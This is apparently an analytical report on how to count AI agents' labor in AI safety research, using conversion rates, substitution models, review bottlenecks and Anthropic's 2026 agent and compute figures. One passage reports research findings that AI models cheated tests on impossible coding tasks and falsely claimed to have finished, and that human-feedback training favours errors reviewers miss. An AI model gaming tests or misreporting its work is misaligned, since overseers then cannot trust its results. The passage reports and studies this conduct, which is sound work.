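With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83, so under this model, producing eight times as much code yields less than three times as much research. Kwa found that U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can substitute for other work.

Other assumptions matter more. If AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, Kwa's range falls to 2.33–2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI (interval 1.22–2.57). Correcting for that as well lowers Kwa's range to 1.84–2.08. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and any help with other work would add to that. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

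The share β matters especially for safety research because it varies widely. A researcher who spent 10% of their time coding would get an uplift of only 8^0.1 = 1.23 from the same eightfold increase. If pull requests are a fair measure of code, applying the formula with β = 0.5 to He and colleagues' 1.46 gives an uplift of 1.21. With that uplift, 1,100 people do the work of 1,330, compared with 4,400 with the uplift Anthropic's staff reported.

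The pace of progress also depends on experiment compute, so it need not rise by the same factor as researchers' output. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that an uplift of 2.83 speeds up AI research and development by a factor of 1.77 if compute stays the same. This may explain why Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain while the company said its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two.

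### Result parity

Result parity leaves out how much code anyone wrote and how many attempts they made. Let h(s) be the hours people need to reach a score s, and a(s) the agent-hours needed to reach the same score. The conversion rate is then

r = h(s) / a(s).

Failed attempts need no special treatment because the hours spent on them are counted for both people and agents. But r can change with the score. If people take 20 hours to reach a score of 50 and agents take 10, r is 2 at that score. If people take 100 hours to reach a score of 80 and agents take 200, r is 0.5 there.

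The August alignment experiment allows a rough estimate of r. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, which its author had developed in up to eight hours. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five agents, they come to 32 agent-hours, and r is 8/32, or 0.25. But the 32 hours include the agents' unsuccessful ideas, so the human total should include the researchers' unsuccessful ideas too. Researchers submitted 30 proposals for seven failures. At eight hours each, that is about 34 hours per failure, which raises r to 1.1. The comparison is still uneven because only the agents could see their scores.

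The method stops working when people never reach the agents' score. In the April experiment, two researchers recovered 0.23 of the performance gap in about 112 hours, and the agents recovered 0.97 in 800 agent-hours. This shows only that h(0.97) is more than 112 hours, so r is more than 0.14. Extending the human result in a straight line gives 472 hours and an r of 0.59. If instead each doubling of human effort added 0.05 to the score, people would need more than three million hours. We can't tell from the experiment which estimate is closer to the truth.

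This problem will probably become more common. In a July note on measuring models, METR (2026) describes both people and agents by how much they need to spend to reach a given score. METR also warns that many human benchmarks stop being useful as models get very good.

A long public record of human progress helps with this conversion because it shows how much effort each further improvement takes. METR (2026) recommends records for tasks that resemble real AI research, have many contributors and let agents compete under similar conditions. One such task is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another July study, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that each 1% improvement now costs $2,500 in human labor. The Decoder reports that this figure comes from about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors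 and estimates by an AI model. An agent that made training 3% faster would therefore get credit for about 48 researcher-hours. METR also proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. Alignment research doesn't seem to have a comparable public record yet.

Even a good rate for one problem may be badly wrong for a similar one. Six models made only small contributions when METR had them work on the speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. In Anthropic's own test of speeding up the training of a small model, Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But contributors to the speedrun had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and Anthropic warns that its figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting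 code leaves. A conversion rate from a new alignment benchmark could be similarly inflated, and might fall once people and agents have found the easy gains.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | Which way it errs | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | Completed tasks, the human time for each, and time spent checking | Usually too high, because of Cadillac tasks and unnoticed failures | The organization running the agents, or anyone if the work is public |
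| Uplift from surveys | Careful guesses about working without AI | Probably too high | Managers who can compare the answers with output |
| Uplift from trials | People willing to do some tasks without AI | Now probably too low, because keen users stay out | The researchers running the trial, and others if they release the data |
| Uplift from output records | Records for each person from before and after AI | Too high if the added output is worth less, and possibly too low if adopters are compared only with people who haven't started | Researchers with access to the records |
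| Result parity | A reliable score and human results at several levels of effort | Either way, with only a lower bound above the best human score | Anyone with the test and money to pay researchers |

A laboratory could improve on task time as a measure fairly cheaply. Before agents start, it could write down which tasks it would otherwise have given to a person. Afterward, it could pick 30 of the completed tasks at random and pay researchers to do them with their usual AI tools but without seeing the agents' work. If the tasks averaged eight hours, this would cost about $36,000 at $150 an hour. The result would apply only to that kind of work and would soon go out of date, but it wouldn't depend on a judge model's estimate or on anyone's memory of working without AI.

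## Combining human and AI labor into one quantity

A conversion rate turns agents' work into researcher-equivalents. Adding the result to a headcount, as in R = H + rA, also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes. This means that if a researcher-equivalent of agent work can replace one person today, it must still be able to do so when agents outnumber people ten to one, and even when no people are left.

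Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if human researchers differed only in how much they produce, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a large number of mediocre AI agents.

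Simply adding AI copies to the human headcount is right only when the AI can do everything a human researcher does. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use this sum in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* because they are modeling a hypothetical AI of that kind. Today's agents run experiments well but often misjudge what the results mean, so they replace only part of a researcher's work.

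### A formula for imperfect substitutes

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to combine inputs that only partly replace each other. Let H be the number of human researchers and let A now stand for the agents' work after conversion into researcher-equivalents. Effective labor L, which combines the two, is

L = (0.5 H^ρ + 0.5 A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) is at most 1, and the lower it is, the less easily agents and people replace each other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows L for 1,000 people and 10,000 researcher-equivalents of agent work.

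| ρ | σ | L | L with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 5,500 | No limit |
| Close to 0 | 1 | About 3,160 | No limit |
| −1 | 0.5 | About 1,820 | 2,000 |

At ρ = −1, L is 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/10,000), or about 1,818. Adding agents shrinks only the second fraction, so L stays below 1 / (0.5/1,000) = 2,000 however many are added. A field that already has 10,000 agents could therefore gain at most 10% by adding a million more.

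Under this formula, adding one person raises L by as much as adding (A/H)^(1−ρ) researcher-equivalents of agent work. In this example, that amount is 1 when ρ is 1, 10 when ρ is close to 0, and 100 when ρ is −1. So even an accurate conversion rate isn't enough to determine how much agent work would match the contribution of another person, because that also depends on how much human and agent labor the field already has.

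L is an index, not a headcount. Its weights add up to 1, so 1,000 people and 1,000 researcher-equivalents of agents give an L of 1,000, not 2,000. Two values of L are comparable if they use the same ρ, but L isn't comparable with McAleese's 1,100. If ρ is 0 or below, L is also zero whenever there are no agents. People did safety research for years without agents, so the formula with fixed weights can't describe how the field has changed since then.

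### The share of tasks that agents can do

Tadepalli's version solves both problems by letting the weights depend on α, the share of research tasks that agents can do at all. In the notation used here, it is

L = [α^(1/σ) A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With α at 0, L is H. With α at 0.5, it is twice the index above. The formula holds until α reaches A/(H + A), which is 91% in this example. Below that point, people work only on the tasks that agents can't do, and each of those tasks gets less labor than each task agents can do. Above it, agents have so many tasks to cover that some people work on those tasks too, and effective labor equals H + A only in this range.

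With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the formula gives the following results for the same 1,000 people and 10,000 researcher-equivalents.

| Share of tasks agents can do | Effective labor | Effective labor with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,710 | 1,770 |
| 50% | 4,280 | 5,910 |
| 80% | 9,920 | 62,000 |

If agents can do a fifth of the tasks, ten agents per person raise effective labor by only 71%. The value of σ matters less. With the share of tasks agents can do held at 50%, raising σ from 0 to 0.83, Tadepalli's whole range, increases effective labor from 2,000 to about 5,530.

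α is hard to observe because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast α grows, assuming that agents can do every task shorter than their horizon and none that are longer. In the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. That estimate depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and Tadepalli considers a range from about 30% to 73%.

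Task length is also a doubtful guide to safety research. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that worked for six days, but reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

### Amdahl's law

A simpler rule needs no elasticity. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

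1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a researcher spends four days a week coding and running experiments and one day choosing questions and checking results. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times as fast, those four days of work take 0.4 days. The whole week's work then takes 1.4 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if the agents worked instantly, the one day of human work would remain, so the speedup cannot exceed 5 times.

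A blog post applies Amdahl's law to the results of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of AI coding tools. Autocomplete made coding 1.36 times as fast, but the whole process up to release only 1.10 times as fast, which implies that the tool sped up about 35% of the work. Even if coding had taken no time, the whole process would have been only 1.54 times as fast. Newer agents can do more than autocomplete, so they probably speed up a larger share of the work.

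Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, which is equivalent to setting σ to 0. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how strong this shift is. If researchers once spent half their time coding and code could not replace any other work, their code output could at most have doubled. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold increase would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The argument is weaker if much of the new code is padding or has little use.

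The law also takes the human share of the work as given. Liang (2026) models where that share comes from. In this model, a task consists of many small decisions, and people have to make the fraction that the agent's earlier experience doesn't cover. Specifying, verifying and correcting the work also take longer as the task grows. A project ten times as large therefore needs ten times as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but human effort stays proportional to the project's size until agents need no human judgment at all. This is a theoretical result from a deliberately simple model, but it fits the fact that review has become a constraint at companies where agents write most of the code.

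### Copies that duplicate each other's work

A thousand copies of an agent may do much less than a thousand times the work of one, because some of them try the same things. A common way to allow for this is to count N agents as N^λ, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. With 100 agents, this gives about 40 times the work of one if λ is 0.8, and 10 times if λ is 0.5.

A laboratory could measure λ by giving the same problem to teams of different sizes. If five agents take 40 hours to reach a certain score and ten take 25 hours, doubling the team makes it 1.6 times as fast. Then 2^λ = 1.6, so λ is about 0.68. In Tadepalli's model, the available data determine λ only in combination with other parameters.

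The two Anthropic experiments offer indirect evidence about λ. Wen and colleagues sorted the April agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and tracked how evenly nine agents spread across them. The agents with assigned directions stayed spread out and scored better, while the others converged on a few families, such as self-training. This suggests that λ was low for the undirected agents and that a few words of instruction raised it.

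The August results make diversity look less important. Using a similar measure, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. Across the ten alignment failures, diversity stayed about the same or declined slightly while scores kept rising. This may be because the August agents could see a leaderboard and extend each other's code, so agents working on similar methods were often refining them rather than repeating them. But the April agents shared code too. The measure may also be too coarse, because two methods from the same family can differ in ways that matter. Low diversity is a reason to suspect duplication, but we can't derive a value for λ from it.

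The correct discount also depends on how the conversion rate was measured. A rate measured on a five-agent team already reflects any duplication within that team, so when the rate is applied to 500 agents, the discount should cover only the growth from 5 to 500. With λ at 0.5, the 500 agents do 100^0.5 = 10 times the work of the original five, or as much as 50 agents at the measured rate.

People also duplicate each other's work. If the same λ applies to everyone and returns are logarithmic, the benefit is k ln(L^λ) + c, which equals λk ln(L) + c. This lowers the value of the next researcher by the same factor every year, so comparisons between years don't change. Agents need a separate discount only to the extent that they duplicate more work than people do, which seems likely for copies of one model, at least when they aren't assigned research directions.

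The discount need not be permanent. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility of investing in technologies that make AI research easier to parallelize. Automation could also speed up research without adding more copies if each copy developed better judgment.

### Review and unchecked work

Agents' results also need checking. Suppose a team has 400 hours a week for review and each result takes four hours to check, so it can check 100 results a week. If its agents produce 1,000 a week, the other 900 go unread. Those 900 should count as zero if nobody can tell the good from the bad and nobody acts on them. Doubling the number of agents would then add nothing to effective labor, while another reviewer working 40 hours a week would add ten checked results a week.

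Work that no person has read may still have been checked. Chen and colleagues say the August agents produced far more methods than people could have inspected by rerunning them. But software scored each method, and an AI monitor read its code. Each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and couldn't change it afterward. People could then read the descriptions of the best methods. Counting that work is reasonable, but only to the extent that one trusts the benchmarks and the monitor.

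Checking a sample can be enough when individual errors do little harm. If agents write 1,000 test questions and reviewers find that 3 of a random 30 are broken, a researcher may be able to use the whole set and allow for an error rate of roughly 10%. Sampling would be too risky for a 1,000-step proof, where a single error can invalidate the conclusion.

### Results that mislead

An unread result is worth nothing, but a wrong result that people believe can cost more than the agent's other work is worth. Let q be the chance that a result is correct, v the hours a person would have needed to produce it, and t the hours spent checking it. Let d be the share of wrong results that reviewers catch, and h the hours lost when people rely on one they missed. The average value of a result, in researcher-hours, is

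qv − t − (1 − q)(1 − d)h.

If q = 0.9, v = 8, t = 1 and d = 0.5, this comes to 6.2 − 0.05h. The agent's contribution is negative whenever relying on a wrong result wastes more than 124 hours, even though nine out of ten of its results are correct. Faster review can lower this break-even point. If reviewers spent half an hour on each result and caught only 20% of the errors, it would fall to about 84 hours.

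Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the fullest case for worrying about this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model shows about a much more capable one. Training on human feedback rewards an agent for work that looks correct to people, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

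Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

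Correct results can also mislead when people combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. The extra papers might add little. By a standard formula, if the errors in N equally reliable estimates have a correlation of c with each other, their average is as informative as N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent estimates. If c is 0.5, ten papers are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of papers is as informative as more than 2. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than those of ten human teams.

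In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, which would make h far larger than 124 hours. Agents could then have a negative effect overall even if almost all their work was correct.

Chen and colleagues reply that this danger is smaller for the problems they studied, because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. That is a good defense of their own experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that seem clear-cut still involve many judgment calls, such as which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a test. People made most of those choices before the August agents started.

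Human research also contains undetected errors, but a headcount gives every researcher full credit. Treating agents consistently means discounting their work only for errors beyond those a person would have made. Bowkis and colleagues argue that more errors could survive in agents' work than in people's, but they don't measure the difference. Even with such a measurement, harmful work couldn't be entered in the constant-elasticity formula as negative labor, because the formula isn't defined for negative amounts. The practical solution is to count misleading work as zero and estimate its harm separately.

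### Estimates for AI research, and whether they apply to safety

Published values of σ vary widely, mostly because they describe different pairs of inputs.

| Source | What replaces what | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Agents and researchers | 0.61 (assumed; range 0 to 0.83) |
| Kwa | Coding and other research work | At least 0.5 |
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | AI-written code and human review | 0.25 |
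| Whitfill and Wu | Experiment compute and researchers | 2.58, or about 0 |

Only Tadepalli's value is for substitution between AI agents and human researchers, and it isn't a measurement. Tadepalli writes that "No estimate of σ exists" for this pair. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, and the values in such models draw on how easily whole economies replace labor with capital.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates come from the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee, which makes compute and researchers look like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, it seemed unable to replace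 researchers at all. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. They don't claim to know which estimate is right.

The difference matters because agents need experiments to work on. If σ for experiment compute is about 0, additional agents are useless once experiments run short. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which Kwa cites, is between these extremes. He estimates that research progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55, so doubling effective labor with the same compute would make research 1.46 times as fast.

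In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate AI's overall effect on AI research instead of a single elasticity. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From engineers' reported uplift, they roughly calculate that each additional point has raised research productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each point would need to raise productivity by 15%. They list shortages of human labor, experiment compute and agent compute among the things that could weaken the effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for a bottleneck in data, compute or experiments isn't overwhelming.

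All of these numbers come from software development, AI development or the wider economy, and safety research differs from these in two ways that have opposite effects. Experiments may limit safety research less, since each method in the August study needed only about 30 minutes on one GPU, though research on the largest models needs far more. The need for judgment probably limits it more. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers trying to improve capabilities can train a model, measure it and try again, whereas alignment researchers can't directly measure what they care about. Agents can therefore probably do a smaller share of alignment tasks than of capabilities tasks.

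That share also varies a great deal within safety research, so separate totals for each kind of work would be more informative than one value of σ for the whole field. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers work on outcome-gradable problems and all 10,000 researcher-equivalents of agent work go to those problems. If agents can do nearly all the tasks, effective labor on those problems is about 10,300. Effective labor on open-ended problems, where the other 700 researchers work, is still 700. Applying Tadepalli's formula to the whole field with α at 50% would give 4,280, which would not show that open-ended work had gained nothing.

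## How AI labor changes measured neglectedness after 2025

To add agents to the field's 1,100 people, one needs to know how many agents work on safety, how long they run and how much human work an hour of their work equals. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures that allow a rough estimate of the first two for one company. Depending on the conversion rate, those agents alone would multiply R by 1.4 to 14.7.

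### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

The figure of 26% for research that Claude "leads" comes from the first of these measurements. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level on Epoch AI's scale. The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February, and nothing had reached AL5 by August. Engadget's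 *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic plotted the level back to August 2025 and believes other developers could do the same with their own data.

Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, and Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The index also rates tasks, so it doesn't show how many hours the agents worked.

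The number of agents comes from the measurement of oversight. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company also analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those decisions all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. Most of the 30,000 were therefore probably not idle sessions left open.

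Anthropic sampled compute use for the week of July 13 to 20, when safety received about 6% of all research compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research.

### What the two percentages cover

Anthropic defines safety by subject, but 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6 to 12% as going toward "safety monitoring", which is misleading if that figure excludes the classifiers.

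Because of the first exclusion, an agent that reduces hallucinations might not count, which is one reason Anthropic calls both percentages conservative. Some safety research also depends more on human expertise than on compute, so a laboratory could employ many safety researchers and still show a small share.

The 12% figure is harder to interpret because it may mix agent compute with experiment compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes it as a share of the compute that AI agents guide, which could include training runs the agents launch.

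The two percentages together limit how much of Anthropic's research compute was AI-driven. If T is all research compute and D is the AI-driven part, then 0.12D is at most 0.06T, because AI-driven safety work can't exceed all safety work. D is therefore at most half of T. The percentages also imply that the AI-driven share of safety compute was slightly more than twice the AI-driven share of other research compute. One likely explanation is that people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly capabilities work. It doesn't follow that safety researchers use more agents per person than their colleagues do.

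Both percentages also leave out the compute that serves customers. Dean and Larsen give a made-up company disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. That 4% is about 6% of the research compute. Two companies with the same allocation could therefore report different safety shares if they used different denominators.

Differences like this make it hard to compare Anthropic's figures with those of other companies. Anthropic calls its metrics prototypes and says comparison would need common methods and independent verification. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi explains that in November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Perplexity gives some idea of how capable the models are, but not of how much labor goes to safety.

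METR has since seen more of Anthropic's internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's November report, which estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR was told that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people and less from AI working fully autonomously. METR also had access to headcounts and to Anthropic's spending on agents over time, which are close to the data needed to estimate R. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

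### An illustrative total

This calculation is illustrative because its inputs come from different measurements. If 12% of the 30,000 agents work on safety, that is 3,600 agents. Each runs 168 hours a week, or 4.2 FTE, so they supply 15,120 FTE of running time. The table converts that time at four rates and adds each result to 1,100 people.

| Conversion | Researcher-hours per agent-hour | Agents' FTE | R with agents | Increase in R | Value of the next researcher |
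|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock parity | 1 | 15,120 | 16,220 | 14.7-fold | 7% |
| Result parity, low estimate from August | 0.25 | 3,780 | 4,880 | 4.4-fold | 23% |
| Wage parity at $22.50 an hour | 0.15 | About 2,270 | About 3,370 | 3.1-fold | 33% |
| Wage parity at $4 an hour | 0.027 | About 400 | About 1,500 | 1.4-fold | 73% |

The last column compares the next researcher's value with what it would be if R were 1,100, assuming logarithmic returns and treating agents and people as interchangeable. Anthropic spent $22.50 per agent-hour in the April experiment, including training runs. The $4 figure is from August and covers only inference. Both wage-parity rows use a wage of $150 an hour.

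On the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a 14.7-fold increase in R would lower AI safety's neglectedness score by 2.3 points and a 1.4-fold increase by 0.3, so neither would erase a four-point lead over another problem. But the smaller increase would leave a grant for another safety researcher's salary worth 73% of its former value and the larger only 7%, a difference that could easily decide whether a funder makes the grant.

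The top row is hard to believe. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which would mean about 30 agents for each of them. If they spent a full 40-hour week supervising, each agent-hour would get about 28 seconds of their attention. Anthropic says the headcount is too low, but even twice as many staff could give each agent-hour less than a minute. People must therefore be relying on automated checks for most of the agents' work, and counting every agent-hour as a full researcher-hour would require great confidence in those checks.

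McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, applied to all 1,100 people, would add about 110 in six months. Even at the lowest conversion rate, shown in the bottom row, the agents add nearly four times that many. An annual headcount would miss most of the change.

### Why the inputs don't match

The calculation applies safety's share of compute to the number of agents, which assumes that safety agents use as much compute as other agents. If a safety agent used half as much, 12% of the compute would run about 21% of the agents, or 6,400. If it used twice as much, the same compute would run only about 1,900. The estimate is even less reliable if the 12% includes training runs.

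The dates and scope differ too. The compute share is from one week in July, which a deadline or a large experiment could easily have distorted, and the agent count is from August. McAleese's headcount dates from September 2025. The agent count covers only one internal platform, so it leaves out any safety agents running elsewhere at Anthropic. It also includes engineering as well as research, and some of that engineering may fall outside the work the 12% applies to.

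The price of $4 an hour also comes from the August experiment, which used five agents at a time on small models. Anthropic may pay more or less than that to run agents on its own hardware. Using a 168-hour week assumes that 30,000 is the average number of agents running over day and night. If most of them stopped when staff went home, clock parity would give a figure closer to 3,600 FTE than to 15,120.

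A larger correction comes from counting each task under whoever led it, which excludes agents that help people with AL3 tasks. In Anthropic's index, 26% of the work was at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so Claude led at most 29% of the work in which it had a substantial role. If the same fraction applied to the 3,600 safety agents, about 1,040 of them would count. R would then rise 5-fold by clock parity and 1.1-fold by wage parity at $4. That fraction may be too low for agent-hours, because an agent that leads a task probably runs for longer than one that waits for instructions. But METR found that most of the speedup came from assistance, which suggests that the correction is substantial.

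The illustration leaves out agents at other companies, universities and nonprofits, so the total for the field could still be higher. A better estimate would need the average number of safety agents at each organization over several months, the share that lead their own tasks, and a conversion rate measured on the same kind of work. Anthropic could probably calculate the first two from its existing records.

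### Total effort and safety's share of it

Judging whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research requires safety's share of all AI research labor rather than these totals, because that share can fall even as the amount of safety labor rises. Suppose a company runs 10,000 research agents and puts 12% of them on safety. A year later it runs 100,000 and puts 6% on safety. Its safety agents have increased from 1,200 to 6,000, but its other agents have increased from 8,800 to 94,000.

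The number of safety agents helps a donor or job seeker estimate how much one more person would add. Safety's share of the total is more useful to a regulator or board member who wants to know whether a company is falling behind on safety. A low share doesn't by itself make the next researcher valuable, though people sometimes call a problem neglected on that basis.

Suppose the benefit B depends on the ratio of safety labor S to capabilities labor C, so that B = k ln(S/C). This equals k ln(S) − k ln(C), so one more unit of safety labor adds about k/S whatever C is. In the example, safety labor has fallen relative to capabilities labor, yet the next safety researcher adds a fifth as much benefit as before.

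The result is stronger in a model where safety and capabilities compete directly. If the chance of a good outcome is S/(S + C), one more unit of safety labor adds C/(S + C)². In the example, the chance falls from 12% to 6%, and the value of the next researcher falls by a factor of about nine because one person makes less difference when both sides have far more labor. More capable AI could still make safety work worth more by raising the stakes, but in the 80,000 Hours framework that belongs under scale.

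A company can also raise safety's share of its research compute without doing any more safety work. If it moves half of its research compute from capabilities to serving customers, a 6% share becomes 12%. Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if companies coordinated to slow development. Dean and Larsen illustrate such a shift with invented numbers, in which capabilities research drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

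Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where additional safety compute should come from. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces the later risk of catastrophe. Taking compute from capabilities research, unlike taking it from customers, delays new capabilities. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also postpones better services.

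The safety share of research compute would be nearly the same whether a company doubled its safety compute by taking compute from customers or from capabilities research. If the company started with 6 units for safety and 94 for capabilities, taking 6 units from customers would raise the safety share to 12 out of 106, or 11.3%. Taking them from capabilities would raise it to 12 out of 100, or 12%. To tell which policy the company had followed, one would also need to know its total capabilities compute.

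In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend heavily on its assumption about how safety research reduces risk. Still, in this example, more safety work provides most of the benefit even when capabilities research doesn't slow down.

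In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) share Dean and Larsen's preference for a strict definition, which tends to make safety's share look small. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for a limit on compute, but a theorist's year of work on a proof uses almost no compute and ought to count as a full year of safety labor.

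### Differences between problems

Agents aren't spread evenly over the field. The published successes are on outcome-gradable problems, so a company that wants results has good reason to put its agents on them. The next table assumes the extreme case, in which all 3,600 agents work on such problems. McAleese counts about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy and 600 in technical research. The split of the 600 into 200 on outcome-gradable problems and 400 on open-ended ones is invented.

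| Kind of work | People | Total, wage parity at $4 | Total, clock parity | Value of the next person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-gradable technical research | 200 | About 600 | 15,320 | 33% or 1% |
| Open-ended technical research | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 500 | 500 | 500 | 100% |

The next person's value for the field as a whole was 73% or 7% in the earlier table, but neither figure is right for any of these rows. A donor who used the average would overvalue another project tuning small models against benchmarks and undervalue a governance project.

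Agents do some useful work in the lower rows, such as literature searches and engineering, but R excludes this work when a person leads it. Open-ended problems may also benefit indirectly when agents take over gradable work and the people who used to do it move to those problems. The next headcount should include these people.

The values in the last column apply only to people whose work the agents can replace. Someone who joins the area in the first row to write benchmarks for the agents is worth more than the 33% or 1% listed.

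### Differences between organizations

All of the AI labor in the illustration belongs to one company, Anthropic. Whether it reduces the need for work elsewhere depends on what Anthropic does with the results. When a company publishes a training method, others no longer need to develop it themselves, and Anthropic has released the code for both of its experiments on automated alignment research. If a company keeps a fix to itself, the problem is as neglected as before for any other developer who has it, because that developer still has to solve it.

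Some safety work also loses much of its value when the company being judged does it. A developer's own agents can test its models, but outsiders have less reason to trust the results than if an independent evaluator had run the tests. Thousands of agents inside a company don't make independent evaluation less neglected, and they may increase the need for it, because someone has to check their work.

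Smaller organizations probably run fewer agents for reasons other than a general shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years.

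Money is a more immediate obstacle. Running 3,600 agents around the clock for a year at $4 an hour each costs about $126 million, not counting the GPUs their experiments need. A nonprofit with $1 million a year for agents could keep about 29 running. It would also have to use the models that companies make available, which may be weaker than the ones those companies use internally.

### Large grants for automated safety work

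Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, has proposed a way to reduce this gap. Speaking for himself, he wants funders to offer grants that would let a project spend $100 million or more on compute or model use for automated safety work. His argument assumes that AI will become extremely capable soon, in which case he thinks funders should spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. Higher salaries and faster hiring couldn't absorb that much money in time, but spending on AI agents might.

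Hobbhahn wants funders to announce the program publicly because people with ambitious plans currently assume they can't get such large sums. A team that had built a pipeline worth scaling up could then expect a quick decision. He would let companies apply as well as nonprofits and universities, if the money stayed with the project and recipients published their work in enough detail to benefit the public. His own organization, Apollo, could apply, since it is building a monitoring product and monitoring is one of his main examples.

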